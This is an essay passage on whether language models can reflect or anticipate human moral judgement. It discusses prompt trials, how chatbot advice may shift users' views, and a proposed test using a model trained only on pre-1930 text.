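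People, too, judge their upbringing by standards it gave them. But a man raised in a family of trappers can marry into a family of vegetarians, and the two families can argue. Copies of one model share the same training, so agreement among a thousand of them may be no more reliable than the judgement of one.

One proposed remedy is to lead a model in steps from what it can be certain of to a moral framework it has worked out for itself. In a trial of the first step, all 20 fresh chats with ChatGPT 5.5 accepted a version of Descartes' "I think, therefore I am". However, the prompt was developed from earlier conversations and already answered the objections that models had raised. The trial therefore shows that a carefully prepared argument can get a model to agree, but not that a model can reach the conclusion by itself. The steps that deal with values would have the same problem, because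 whoever wrote them would be doing much of the reflection.

### Models that change the opinions they are meant to mirror

A model that mirrors human moral judgement is less useful if people start to adopt its judgements. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* warns that if ChatGPT picks up its users' moral leanings, it is likely to reinforce those leanings by repeating them as advice. Another paper reports in its title that *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, so advice can affect users even when it is inconsistent.

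Post-training can also exaggerate a common view before it reaches users. In the example about moving an elderly father into a care home, 74% of writers found the move acceptable, but 98% of the trained model's answers called it acceptable. Suppose the model's influence on public opinion closed a tenth of the remaining gap each year. After ten years, support would have risen from 74% to about 90%. Researchers who ran a new survey would find that the model matched people better than before, and might mistake the effect of its influence for evidence that it had predicted where people's reflection would lead.

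Influence from a chatbot is not always bad, since people who reflect also talk to friends and read books, and a chatbot's argument can be as good as a book's. It is a problem when users change their minds for reasons they would reject if they saw how it had happened. A popular chatbot also pushes millions of people in the same direction, whereas their friends would have influenced them in different ways. To distinguish prediction from influence, researchers could seal a model's predictions before its release and compare them with the views of people who had discussed the question at length without using a model.

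### Letting an old model reflect

Researchers could test whether models can anticipate moral change by using a vintage model such as talkie, whose training data contains almost nothing written after 1930. They could ask it to judge whether hitting a disobedient child is wrong, have it set out and answer the best objections to its judgement, and then ask again. If its judgements regularly moved towards those that people reached decades later, that would be some evidence that a present-day model could anticipate our own later judgements.

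Yakura and colleagues carried out only the first step and did not ask talkie to reconsider its verdicts. It is unclear whether anyone has gone further.

If talkie changed its answers on 12 topics, and each change was equally likely to go either way, at least ten would match later opinion about 2% of the time by chance. But many of the changes in opinion since 1930 share a theme. If a model applied the single principle that women and men should be treated equally, it would get several topics right at once, and this should count as one success. The test should also include causes that reformers supported in 1930 and later generations rejected. Many educated people then favoured sterilising those they considered unfit to have children. A model that always gave the reformers' answer would do well on married women's work and very badly on sterilisation.

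Modern views could spoil the result in several ways. The model could learn how later readers judged an old novel from a single modern introduction to it. Developers might pass on their own views when they trained it to hold a conversation, and researchers might hint at the expected answer when they wrote the objections. It would be safer to have the model produce the objections, or to take them from books of the period. But talkie is also small, so if it reflected badly, nobody could tell whether reflection in general fails to anticipate moral change or whether this model was just bad at it.

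Some moral changes also depended on facts and events that nobody could have predicted in 1930. The contraceptive pill probably helped change opinions about sex before marriage, and later research on children may have helped change opinions about caning. Reflective judgement is supposed to be well informed, so researchers could give talkie the later findings without the later moral opinions. Even then, a match would only show that the model had predicted what people came to think. People in 2026 would still be judging by their own standards whether those opinions came from reflection and whether they were right.

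To study judgements about pain, researchers could ask talkie whether a fur collar justifies leaving a fox in a trap for an hour, have it consider what that hour was like for the fox, and then ask again.
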